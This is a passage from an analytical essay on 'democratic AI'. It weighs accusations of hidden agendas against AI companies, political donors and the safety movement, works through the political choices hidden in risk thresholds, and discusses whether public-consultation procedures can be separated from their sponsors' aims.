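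| Summary | Omissions and softened wording, if the original answers are public | Almost everything, if they aren't |
| Chatbot | Its answers to test questions, if outsiders can use the same version | Its instructions and what it told each participant |
| Use | What the sponsor did and how it explained the decision | Unpublished polls, and how much the result really mattered |

Question wording is among the easiest entry points to check, because anyone who can afford a survey can give half the sample a different version. Facilitation is among the hardest, because nobody can review an unrecorded conversation or repeat it with a different moderator. A participant may remember that the moderator seemed impatient with one side, but nobody can tell from the group's votes whether the moderator or the arguments swayed people.

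Polis is unusually open, since organisers can publish every vote and anyone can read the code. But Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data, which also doesn't record when moderators removed a statement or which statements each participant saw. Chatbots pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. This would work for a chatbot that treats everyone alike, but it could miss one that tailors its arguments to each participant, unless auditors could also see real conversations.

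These checks can reveal a tilt but little about its cause. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug stopped Polis from applying its formula, so every statement had roughly the same chance of appearing. Gelauff found the bug because the code was public. If a company had made the same change on purpose in private software, outsiders would have seen only the votes.

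## Whose agendas have been advanced in the name of democratic AI?

Critics have accused progressives, AI companies, supporters of American leadership in AI and the AI safety movement of passing off contested aims as the public's will or as technical necessity. Others say that conservatives are excluded when AI companies seek outside views. The critics usually have good evidence that the accused wanted something and stood to benefit from it, but much less evidence that anyone hid it.

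### Progressives and the will of the people

Masley objects to a style of argument that he hears mainly from progressives. He distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government, with enough veto points to stop any group from imposing its idea of a good life on everyone else. Homogenizing democracy is the idea that a majority of good people already agree, openly or secretly, on the right values, and that society should follow them. On this view, anyone who disagrees looks like part of a powerful elite, so nobody has to compromise with them.

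His main example is a small town whose residents vote on everything anyone wants to build there. Suppose 80% are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If most of the Catholics believe the mosque would teach a false religion, they will probably vote it down. The harmless-sounding rule that a town should control its own land lets the majority here decide where, or whether, a minority can worship.

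Masley sees the same problem in disputes about data centres. Opponents often say that nobody is asking for them and that only billionaires benefit. But about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Masley thinks most people would allow any other product to exist if a quarter of people liked it, half hated it and a quarter didn't care. In his view, saying that "no one" wants AI excludes its users from the public whose wishes are supposed to count.

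Masley also thinks that AI models would become much more conservative if people voted on the models' values. He cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and he expects that a model with the median American's views would express uncertainty about evolution. He would prefer communities with different values to have their own models, with none presented as representing everyone.

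Masley's argument is weakest on who is supposed to be doing this. He mostly quotes slogans, and people who say "no one is asking for this" are probably exaggerating rather than proposing a theory of democracy. He suspects that much of the opposition to data centres is "a sublimated authoritarian lurch", but he can't know that. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also had doubts about AI, so such doubts aren't confined to progressives.

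Masley's prediction about the models depends on how people would vote. In Anthropic's experiment, the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the one trained on the company's. That doesn't refute him, because the organisers screened the participants and the counting method tended to drop statements that divided them. A simple majority vote on every contested issue might well produce the model he expects, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tried one. He also accepts that some people in the poll may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson, a mistake that a short briefing would correct.

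Masley's alternative is also political. It leaves a chatbot's values to its maker and the market, which is a contested rule, and he says openly that he is happy for models to reflect values he shares with other city dwellers.

The best case for local control starts with the harm a data centre can do to the people who live near it. A mosque does its neighbours little harm, and American law protects religious groups against discriminatory planning decisions. Nobody has a comparable right to build a data centre, which can take up a lot of land, water and electricity. Suppose one gives a million users around the country a benefit worth $10 a year each, and costs 5,000 residents $500 a year each in noise and higher bills. The benefit totals $10 million a year, four times the $2.5 million cost, but the residents get almost none of it. If they can vote on the data centre, they can refuse it until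 the company offers quieter cooling or a share of the money.

Masley replies that data centres, as far as he can tell, don't harm their neighbours more than other industries do. Even if he is right, towns have a say over other industries too. A bigger problem is that every town might refuse while most of the country wants the service. A national legislature would then have to decide when to overrule the towns.

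Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* supports majority control of AI as a whole with the example of a Toronto fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. It would be absurd to let the company decide whether to make it. Masley largely agrees. He thinks people have a right to democratic control over technologies as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and a right to expect their representatives to respond to the growing power of AI companies. His pluralism protects a person's choice to use a chatbot much more than a company's choice to build superintelligence.

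### OpenAI's principles and its president's money

In his April 2026 statement of principles, Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He added that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs". He didn't specify which decisions he meant, who should make them, or by when.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman presents only two futures, one in which a few companies hold power over superintelligence and one in which everyone has access to it, and leaves out a market with many competing providers. This framing could let OpenAI remain a central supplier while presenting itself as spreading power. The article also asks how the promise of democratic decisions fits with AI labs' spending on super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate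 with candidates.

OpenAI replied to this kind of criticism in June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates, but OpenAI says they did so in a personal capacity and that it doesn't direct the group. The company also asks political groups to be honest about whom they represent.

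The Brockmans gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had announced another $25 million from them, but that Brockman told staff in June he had no plans to give more. Some employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. A group of them later said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

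Anthropic and its chief executive have also put money into politics. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a network that supports tighter rules than Leading the Future does. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one losing candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature.

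OpenAI's distinction between the company and its president is only partly convincing. A donation from Brockman's own account can still protect the value of his company, and he acknowledged to staff that Leading the Future kept affecting OpenAI's reputation. But that isn't evidence that OpenAI controlled the group. Campaign spending is a lawful part of American elections, and voters can resist it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent a combined $250 million, and that in the races where money could have mattered, most of it backed losers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost.

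The principle's vagueness is a better reason for doubt than the donations. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, but it never happened. Truthdig calls this a lie, though outsiders can't easily tell whether Altman lied or abandoned the plan. Either way, ten years later his statement still contains no commitment that anyone could hold him to.

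### "Democratic AI" as American AI

AI companies also use "democratic AI" to mean AI led by the United States and its allies. Amodei has written that "we should arm democracies with AI" (quoted in Truthdig). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he lists export controls on chips among the policies Anthropic has supported.

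This position has merit because Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI and sue an AI company, while people in China have far fewer ways to restrain their government. It therefore matters which country leads, even if neither public chose to enter the race. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors, but it advocates them openly.

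The label becomes misleading when companies apply it to their products abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres, and presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI". The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

Lovely argues that Amodei treats elected governments as a desirable addition for later. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He suggested some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which "would be the work of years". Yet Amodei has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Lovely points out that, on that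 timetable, the public would get a say only after the most important decision.

Amodei's best reply is that an American refusal wouldn't give the public a choice if another country built the technology anyway. His November plan, published four days after Lovely's article, would also let governments block training, not just offer input. But Amodei himself wants to negotiate with China over the pace of AI development, and a deal would weaken his argument about other countries.

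### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep out competitors. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

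Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his main reason, that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but smaller developers can't. If audits and safety reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

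Whether this would happen depends on who has to comply. The start-up in this example can't afford to train a frontier model, so a law covering only frontier developers would cost it nothing. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their guardrails. That answers Sacks's point about the danger, but it strengthens his point about costs, because a law covering those models would apply to many more small firms.

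The airline example also shows that strict safety rules don't have to keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares. After Congress voted in 1978 to end that control, new airlines entered the market even though federal safety rules stayed in force.

Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion but want stronger government. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but observes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

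Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside AI companies could stay independent, because many would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He was writing in September, when Amodei had put more emphasis on voluntary commitments. The November plan calls for legal mandates, which answers part of the criticism but leaves open who would pay the evaluators.

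Sacks's alternative also has beneficiaries. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks product liability should discipline AI companies. That would spare companies the cost of getting approval before a release, and it would work mainly by making them pay after someone has been harmed. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the possibility that Sacks is being hypocritical, because he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles.

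### The safety movement's answer

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers three arguments against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to help their business: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be stupid.

For the first argument, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Others gave up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a decision that could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, so people with a financial interest in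 AI don't always raise alarm about it.

For the second, Alexander points to a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This is strong evidence that Amodei and many others believe what they say, but it doesn't rule out capture. The economist Bruce Yandle described how American Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Anthropic could be in both positions at once, because a sincere founder can still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the version of a safety rule that suits his company.

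The movement hasn't always taken this possibility seriously. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had seen little writing by supporters of such regulation on how capture might undermine their goal of reducing the risk. Regulation that protected two or three companies from competition and scrutiny could leave the most dangerous systems with the people outsiders are least able to check.

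### Does talk of superintelligence hide politics?

The safety movement has also been criticised for leaving out disputes over workers' rights, discrimination and the power of AI companies. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of superintelligence creates an "illusion of neutrality", because almost everyone opposes human extinction and preventing it therefore looks apolitical. Meanwhile, they argue, governments can neglect those other disputes.

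They trace part of the problem to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If ten quadrillion possible future people count equally, it saves ten billion, more than any policy that helps only living people could save. Both calculations use the same risk estimate, so the difference comes entirely from a moral choice about whom to count. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations have no good way to include rights, which many people think a government shouldn't trade away for benefits elsewhere.

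They are right about the calculation, but the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on it. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million deaths on average, not counting future generations. Someone who accepts that estimate has reason to act urgently and can still care about discrimination. Loi and colleagues reply that these probabilities are expert guesses about something unprecedented. That is true, but ignoring the danger also relies on guessing that the probability is close to zero.

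O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the harsher accusation that AI executives warn of catastrophe in order to present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, which he calls "neither accidental nor benign". He also writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom certainly helped to make the idea respectable, but "laundered" implies concealment, and he argued for the idea in public under his own name.

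Money helped to spread these ideas. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows the movement had unusual access to lawmakers. Unions, churches and businesses seek the same kind of access, and the fair question for all these groups is whether they disclose it.

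Loi and colleagues also argue that focusing on distant risks suits companies because it doesn't threaten their current business models. That was easier to believe in 2025. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, and that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely. It is also hard to show that if governments had worried less about superintelligence, they would have done more for people such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

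### Google's ethics council

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council about a week later.

In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who helped set up the council, says James had made "quite serious" transphobic and homophobic remarks. By his account, opponents campaigned for her removal and pressed other members to resign on the grounds that serving beside her implied approval of her views. Several left, and Google's leaders concluded that the effort was a waste of time. He says the episode also ended a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

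More than 2,000 Google employees signed an open letter against James's appointment, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. They argued that AI already harmed some of the groups whose rights she opposed, and that Google had chosen her for her closeness to power. They thought an AI ethics council shouldn't give those groups' opponents a say over the groups' safety.

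The critics had a point about why Google chose her. A company that appoints the head of an influential think tank while conservatives control the White House may be seeking political protection more than a range of opinion. But applied generally, their argument would exclude a large part of the public. Suleyman estimates that 40% of Americans think trans rights are moving too quickly and that 30% want abortion to be illegal. By those estimates, a citizens' assembly of 100 Americans chosen by lot would include about 40 people with the first view and 30 with the second, and anyone unwilling to sit with them could not take part in a representative body.

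James differs from those members because she would not have been chosen by lot. She ran an organisation that lobbied for policies, and her opponents could reasonably ask why Google had given it a seat. They objected publicly, so they were openly trying to exclude her rather than pursuing a hidden agenda.

Suleyman's account also puts too little blame on Google. The council had no power to block a product and saw only what the company chose to show it. Google could have replaced the members who left, or recruited ordinary citizens, but it gave up after a week. That doesn't suggest its leaders were very committed to outside oversight.

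### The choices inside a risk threshold

VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed requiring AI companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Whoever writes a threshold has to make several political choices, even though it looks like an engineering specification.

Suppose a law forbids companies to release any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Engineers might be able to estimate that chance, but other questions would remain:

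- Which harms count? A model with a one in 5,000 chance of killing 1,000 people breaks the law, although it causes only 0.2 deaths a year on average. A chatbot that contributes to 500 separate suicides every year complies, and so does a model that puts a million people out of work. Legislators may have good reasons to fear a catastrophe more than scattered deaths, but no test can tell them to.
- Does the limit apply to each model or to the industry? If 50 models each sit exactly at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5% a year. Over 20 years it is almost 10%. A limit for the whole industry would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the permitted risk between established companies and newcomers.
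- Who gets the benefit of the doubt? Suppose the evaluators' best estimate is one in 20,000, but they can't rule out one in 2,000. The company may release the model if the law uses the best estimate, and may not if the law uses the cautious one.
- What is the comparison? A company may ask regulators to count only the risk that its model adds to those already on the market. If rival models would help a terrorist almost as much, the added risk is tiny. Every company can make the same argument, so the total can keep rising.

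The people who bear the risk may also get none of the benefit. A threshold of one in 10,000 might seem acceptable to a company's shareholders but too high to someone who has never used its products.

"Safety" and "alignment" can conceal similar choices. When OpenAI refused to let its models tailor political messages to individual voters, it was guarding against manipulation, but it was also making a judgement about how election campaigns should work. O'Sullivan complains that the term "alignment" implies the problem is technical rather than political. If a model helps a landlord evict tenants as quickly as the law allows, it does what its user intends, and an engineer could record this as successful alignment. The tenants might still want a law against using AI in this way, and better engineering wouldn't settle whether a legislature should pass it.

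Technical terms are still useful because regulators need definitions they can test. A published threshold also gives opponents something specific to criticize, as Britain's copyright proposal did.

### Evidence of a hidden aim

A sponsor's interest in a result can be weak evidence of deception, though critics often treat it as proof. Suppose an observer thinks a sponsor is equally likely to be candid or deceptive about its aims. Suppose also that 60% of candid sponsors and 90% of deceptive ones would support a rule that helped their business. Learning that the sponsor supported such a rule raises the chance that it is deceptive from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

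If 5% of candid sponsors and 40% of deceptive ones would disguise where their money came from, learning that a sponsor did so raises the chance that it is deceptive from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a sponsor's behavior is evidence of deception only to the extent that deceptive sponsors are more likely than candid ones to behave that way.

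By this standard, the most serious allegation about the election money is a watchdog group's claim that Leading the Future broke federal disclosure rules by routing money through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that more than $30 million moved this way. If the claim is correct, it would be much better evidence of concealment than the Brockmans' $25 million, which the public knew about.

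Private records can also show whether people say the same thing in private as in public, and Amodei's do him some credit. In 2017, while he worked at OpenAI, a policy adviser he had hired proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race, according to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes. Brockman reportedly kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei was therefore associated with calls for cooperation years before he had his own company to protect.

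Lovely cites a slide that emerged in litigation and describes Anthropic's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a ...". The slide is several years old and, taken on its own, might have been a serious plan or a joke. If other internal documents treated rule by AI as a goal, they would contradict Amodei's public support for democratic government.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure in September 2026 drew attention to AI risk. This is a claim about hidden motives, and messages or payments between Coxon and the supposed organisers would support it. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving, which makes the suggestion harder to believe.

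## Can the procedure be separated from the agenda?

The procedure can be separated from the agenda only in part. A sponsor can say what it wants from a consultation and give participants a real chance to reject that aim. But somebody still has to decide who takes part, how large a majority is needed and which rights the majority has to respect, and these are political choices. How much they matter depends on the reason for having the public decide about AI.

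### Why should the public decide?

People disagree about what AI systems should do, and nobody can prove who is right. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that this leaves a "justificatory gap". If a company knew its chatbot's rules were correct, it could justify imposing them on users who objected. Without that knowledge, it needs another justification, and giving everyone the rules affect a say might provide one.

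To decide whether a robot may stand still on an escalator and block the people behind it, someone has to work out which moral, legal and social reasons apply, how strong each one is, and how to combine them. People disagree at every step, and not only about morality. Philosophers also disagree about whether such questions have a single right answer.

The main alternative to consulting the public is to let experts in ethics set the rules. Steingrüber and Baum sort the arguments for public consultation into two kinds. The instrumental arguments are that the public would make better decisions. The non-instrumental arguments are that it is wrong to impose rules on people who had no say, however good the rules are.

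One instrumental argument is that people know their own interests better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum accept that experts may be biased against some groups, but they want evidence that the public would do better. They also cite Brexit, Trump and the climate crisis as cases in which people seem to have voted against their own interests. Many people who voted for Brexit or Trump would say they got what they wanted, so even the choice of examples depends on a contested idea of a good result.

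### The jury theorem

Another instrumental argument relies on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance p of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

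where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one-half, P approaches 1 as the group grows.

| Chance that each member is right | 3 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 35% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A large assembly can be right more often than a very good expert, even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But if members are more likely to be wrong than right, a larger assembly does worse than a smaller one.

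Independence is also hard to achieve, because members of an assembly hear the same speakers. Suppose one briefing in four is misleading, and each member is right 60% of the time after a sound briefing and 40% after a misleading one. With 101 members, the majority is right about 74% of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 75%, because a large assembly is almost always wrong after a misleading briefing.

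As Steingrüber and Baum note, weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence between voters, but its supporters would have to show that the weaker conditions hold for the AI decision in question. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from doubt about whether moral questions have one. The theorem is more useful for factual questions, such as whether a safeguard will work, than for deciding how much risk to accept.

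### Coercion

The non-instrumental case starts from the idea that an AI system can force other people's values on its users. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. It hasn't claimed any authority over you, but it has limited what you can do. Steingrüber and Baum think that anyone who wants to justify democratic decisions in this way has to establish four things, each of which is open to objection:

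1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users. This is true only if users can't easily go elsewhere. A vegan supermarket doesn't coerce people who can buy meat next door.
2. The coercion has no other justification. Some philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty, which might justify the developers' choice without a vote.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it. But the procedure rests on values of its own, such as equal votes, and some people may reject them. People with very different values may also agree on so little that the developers have to fill in the rest.
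4. Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent the coercion. It might, if regulators made sure that people could always choose among AI systems with different values.

One rule for moral uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest expected moral score. Suppose the developers of an AI shopping assistant think there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong and a 70% chance that it is harmless. They score the purchase at −100 if it is wrong and at +10, for the customer's enjoyment, if it is harmless. Allowing it then scores 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, and refusing scores 0, so the assistant refuses. If they change the −100 to −20, allowing the purchase scores +1 and the assistant buys the meat. Even if the rule is sound, whoever chooses the scores decides whether the customer can buy meat through the assistant.

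The coercion argument is fairly weak for a chatbot's tone, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can often try another. It is much stronger for the decision to build superintelligence, since nobody could opt out of living with it. Ovadya and colleagues similarly see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when it helps or harms outsiders, the people it affects can't reasonably opt out, and its effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. They add that switching is harder than it looks when companies build AI into people's devices.

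Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on experts alone or the public alone may not be enough. For at least some uses, they favour combining expert judgement with public input on particular points, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all share the same values. For example, the public might list the reasons that matter, and experts might add any it missed. They leave open who should make which decisions.

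That division can hide a political choice. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* examines the EU's AI Act, which gives companies a legal presumption of compliance if they follow the official technical standards. Industry and technical experts dominate the bodies that write these standards. Unver argues that this makes decisions about acceptable risk and fairness look like technical compliance. A hybrid system therefore needs some way for the public to object when experts classify a question as technical.

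### Good results or a fair procedure?

The reason for asking the public also affects how people should react when they lose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure:

- Perfect procedural justice: there is a separate standard for a good result, and the procedure always meets it. If two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose first.
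- Imperfect procedural justice: there is a separate standard, but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, and even a fair trial sometimes fails.
- Pure procedural justice: there is no separate standard, so whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. A lottery is an example.

Someone who values public decisions for their results already has a standard for a good result, such as fewer deaths or faster growth, and can use it to say that the public got a decision wrong. They can support an assembly as long as it tends to produce good results, but they have a reason to change the procedure if it doesn't.

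Someone who values the procedure because it is fair has to accept results they dislike, but they don't have to agree with them. A person who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone can't believe that a vote to build it makes it safe. They can still admit that they lost a fair vote, stop claiming public support, and campaign openly for another vote.

Most supporters of democratic control probably value both good results and fair procedures. The conflict between the two shows only when a fair procedure produces a result they think is bad, so it is worth asking them in advance what they would do in that case.

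### Every rule favours somebody

The argument that the procedure can't be separated from the agenda begins with what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. A democratic procedure is supposed to justify a decision, but something has to justify the procedure. Voting on the rules doesn't help, because that vote needs rules too.

Deciding who gets a say is one example. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, starts from the principle that people who take part in, use or are affected by an activity should control it. But he accepts that it is hard to tell exactly who is affected and by how much, and that this can change quickly. He also thinks countries are very unlikely to give non-citizens a vote. A national vote on AI would therefore exclude most of the people a dangerous system could harm.

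The size of the majority required can matter just as much. Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes 55 to 45 to stop a company from training a powerful model. Under simple majority rule, the company must stop. With the same votes, it may go ahead if a two-thirds majority is needed to stop it, but must stop if a two-thirds majority is needed to give it permission.

Protecting rights also requires a political commitment. Most democracies would not let a majority order every chatbot to insult a minority religion. That limit is a good one, but some majorities would reject it.

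The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* that a fully inclusive rational consensus is impossible, because every agreement reflects some balance of power and excludes somebody. She wants democracies to give political conflict an outlet, so that people treat their opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their ideas rather than as enemies to destroy. On this view, an assembly that announces what "the public" wants from AI hides a dispute that will continue.

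This is a good reason to distrust a report that records only agreement. But Mouffe also expects political adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even though they disagree about what those words require. Knops (2012) argues that her approach can fit with deliberation if she drops the claim that universal consensus is impossible in principle. Conflict would then show whom an agreement had left out, and further discussion could make the next agreement less one-sided.

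A rule can fail to be neutral among all values without favouring the sponsor. Someone who thinks only experts should rule will reject equal votes, but people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up can both accept them. The two-thirds rule, by contrast, helps one side of this dispute. Organisers can reduce that problem by using the threshold that already applies to similar decisions, or by setting one before anyone knows how people will vote.

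### Letting participants set the agenda

A more hopeful answer is that a procedure becomes independent of its sponsor once participants choose what to discuss. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees set up in 2020, is a partial test. The committees asked about 110 people how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, the point at which it adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. That date was already in British law, and the committees took it for granted in their main question.

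On the final weekend of Climate Assembly UK, members could propose anything else they wanted to tell the government about getting to net zero, with up to three ideas from each small group. According to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, facilitators put 41 proposals, almost entirely in members' own words, to a secret ballot, and 39 passed. The two that failed would both have set a net zero date earlier than 2050.

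A late opportunity to add to the agenda let the members go beyond the question they had been given and raise the issue the committees had left out, the date. But the organisers hadn't planned for the subject, so the members voted on it without hearing new evidence, even though the assembly was supposed to inform them.

Opening the agenda to members earlier would help, but every subject they add takes time from the others. Members can propose only subjects they have thought of. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also warns that experts can capture a deliberative body that doesn't hear from competing experts. Giving members control of the agenda therefore weakens the sponsor's influence but doesn't end it.

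### Declaring an aim and risking defeat

The third answer allows sponsors to have an agenda as long as they declare it and participants can defeat it. Both conditions are necessary. Canada's AI minister announced that he wanted economy-wide adoption, but no question in his survey let people vote against it. Participants can still defeat an agenda that a sponsor hides, but they won't know which parts of the briefing to check most carefully. Britain's government met both conditions in its consultation on copyright, since it named its preferred option and respondents rejected it.

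A determined sponsor can get around this too. If a campaign group has found in private polling that 80% of people agree with it, it risks little by commissioning an assembly and promising to accept the result. It could also declare a respectable aim and conceal another. Requiring sponsors to publish any earlier polling on the subject would help with the first problem, but not much with concealed aims.

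Even so, this is the most practical of the three answers because it doesn't require a neutral procedure or a sponsor without interests. Outsiders can read what the sponsor declared and see whether the opposite result was an option, without having to guess at the sponsor's motives.

### Would Extinction Rebellion accept the opposite result?

Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement known for blocking roads, has campaigned for a citizens' assembly on climate since its early days. In 2020 it demanded that the British government reach net zero by 2025 and be "led by the decisions" of an assembly. If the assembly chose 2040 as the target, the government could not meet both demands.

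On paper, Extinction Rebellion separates the procedure from the agenda. Its guide for activists, *Citizens' Assemblies*, says the movement isn't telling the government what to do about climate change, only that the people should decide. It tells members that they will have to abide by an assembly's recommendations even if they dislike them. Berglund and Schmidt (2020), in *Reimagining Democracy*, see the demand for an assembly as a way to avoid the big question of what needs to be done.

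Other parts of the guide suggest that Extinction Rebellion expects to like the result. The guide says assemblies can propose "more radical solutions", but advises activists to say "brave" instead of "radical" in public. It tells activists who campaign against dirty water to say that an assembly "would demand a better system". The movement's FAQ also requires the assembly's question to cover biodiversity loss and global and social justice, although members would ideally help to write it. By insisting on these subjects, the movement sets part of the agenda in advance, though it does so openly, and most campaigns choose their words carefully.

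Climate Assembly UK came close to the opposite result. Of its members, 35% supported changing the target to an earlier date, 36% opposed it and 28% were unsure or didn't mind. Aiming for an earlier date that would not be legally binding also had 35% support, with 40% against.

On the day the report came out, Extinction Rebellion (2020) complained that Parliament had stopped experts from telling members whether 2050 was soon enough, and that members were "not able to question the framing" of the target. It quoted a supporter who wanted to "do it again" with a more realistic sense of urgency. It didn't mention the two votes. In *The Spectator*, Ross Clark called the complaint "simply not true", because the assembly had discussed an earlier date and voted on it.

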